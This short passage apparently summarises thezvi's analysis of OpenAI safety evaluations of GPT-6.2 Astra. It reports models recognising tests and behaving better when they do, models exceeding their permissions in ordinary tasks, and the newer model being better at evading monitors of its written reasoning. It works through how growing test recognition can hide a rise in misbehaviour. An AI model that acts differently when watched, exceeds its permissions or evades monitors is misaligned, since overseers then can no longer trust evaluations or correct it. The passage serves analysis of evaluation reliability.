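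GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore mean that OpenAI is losing ground. If models behave well whenever they recognize a test, growing recognition can hide a decline. For example, a model that exceeds its permissions in 4% of ordinary tasks and recognizes half of all tests would have a measured rate of 2%. A successor that exceeds them in 8% of ordinary tasks but recognizes three-quarters of tests would have the same measured rate.

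OpenAI partly addresses this problem by testing models on tasks that resemble their actual work. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered roughly half as many serious warnings about misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks should be harder for a model to distinguish from real ones, but the count still depends on a monitor detecting the misbehavior. According to findings that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI would therefore need people to read some of the tasks that the monitor had passed before trusting a low count for the newer model.
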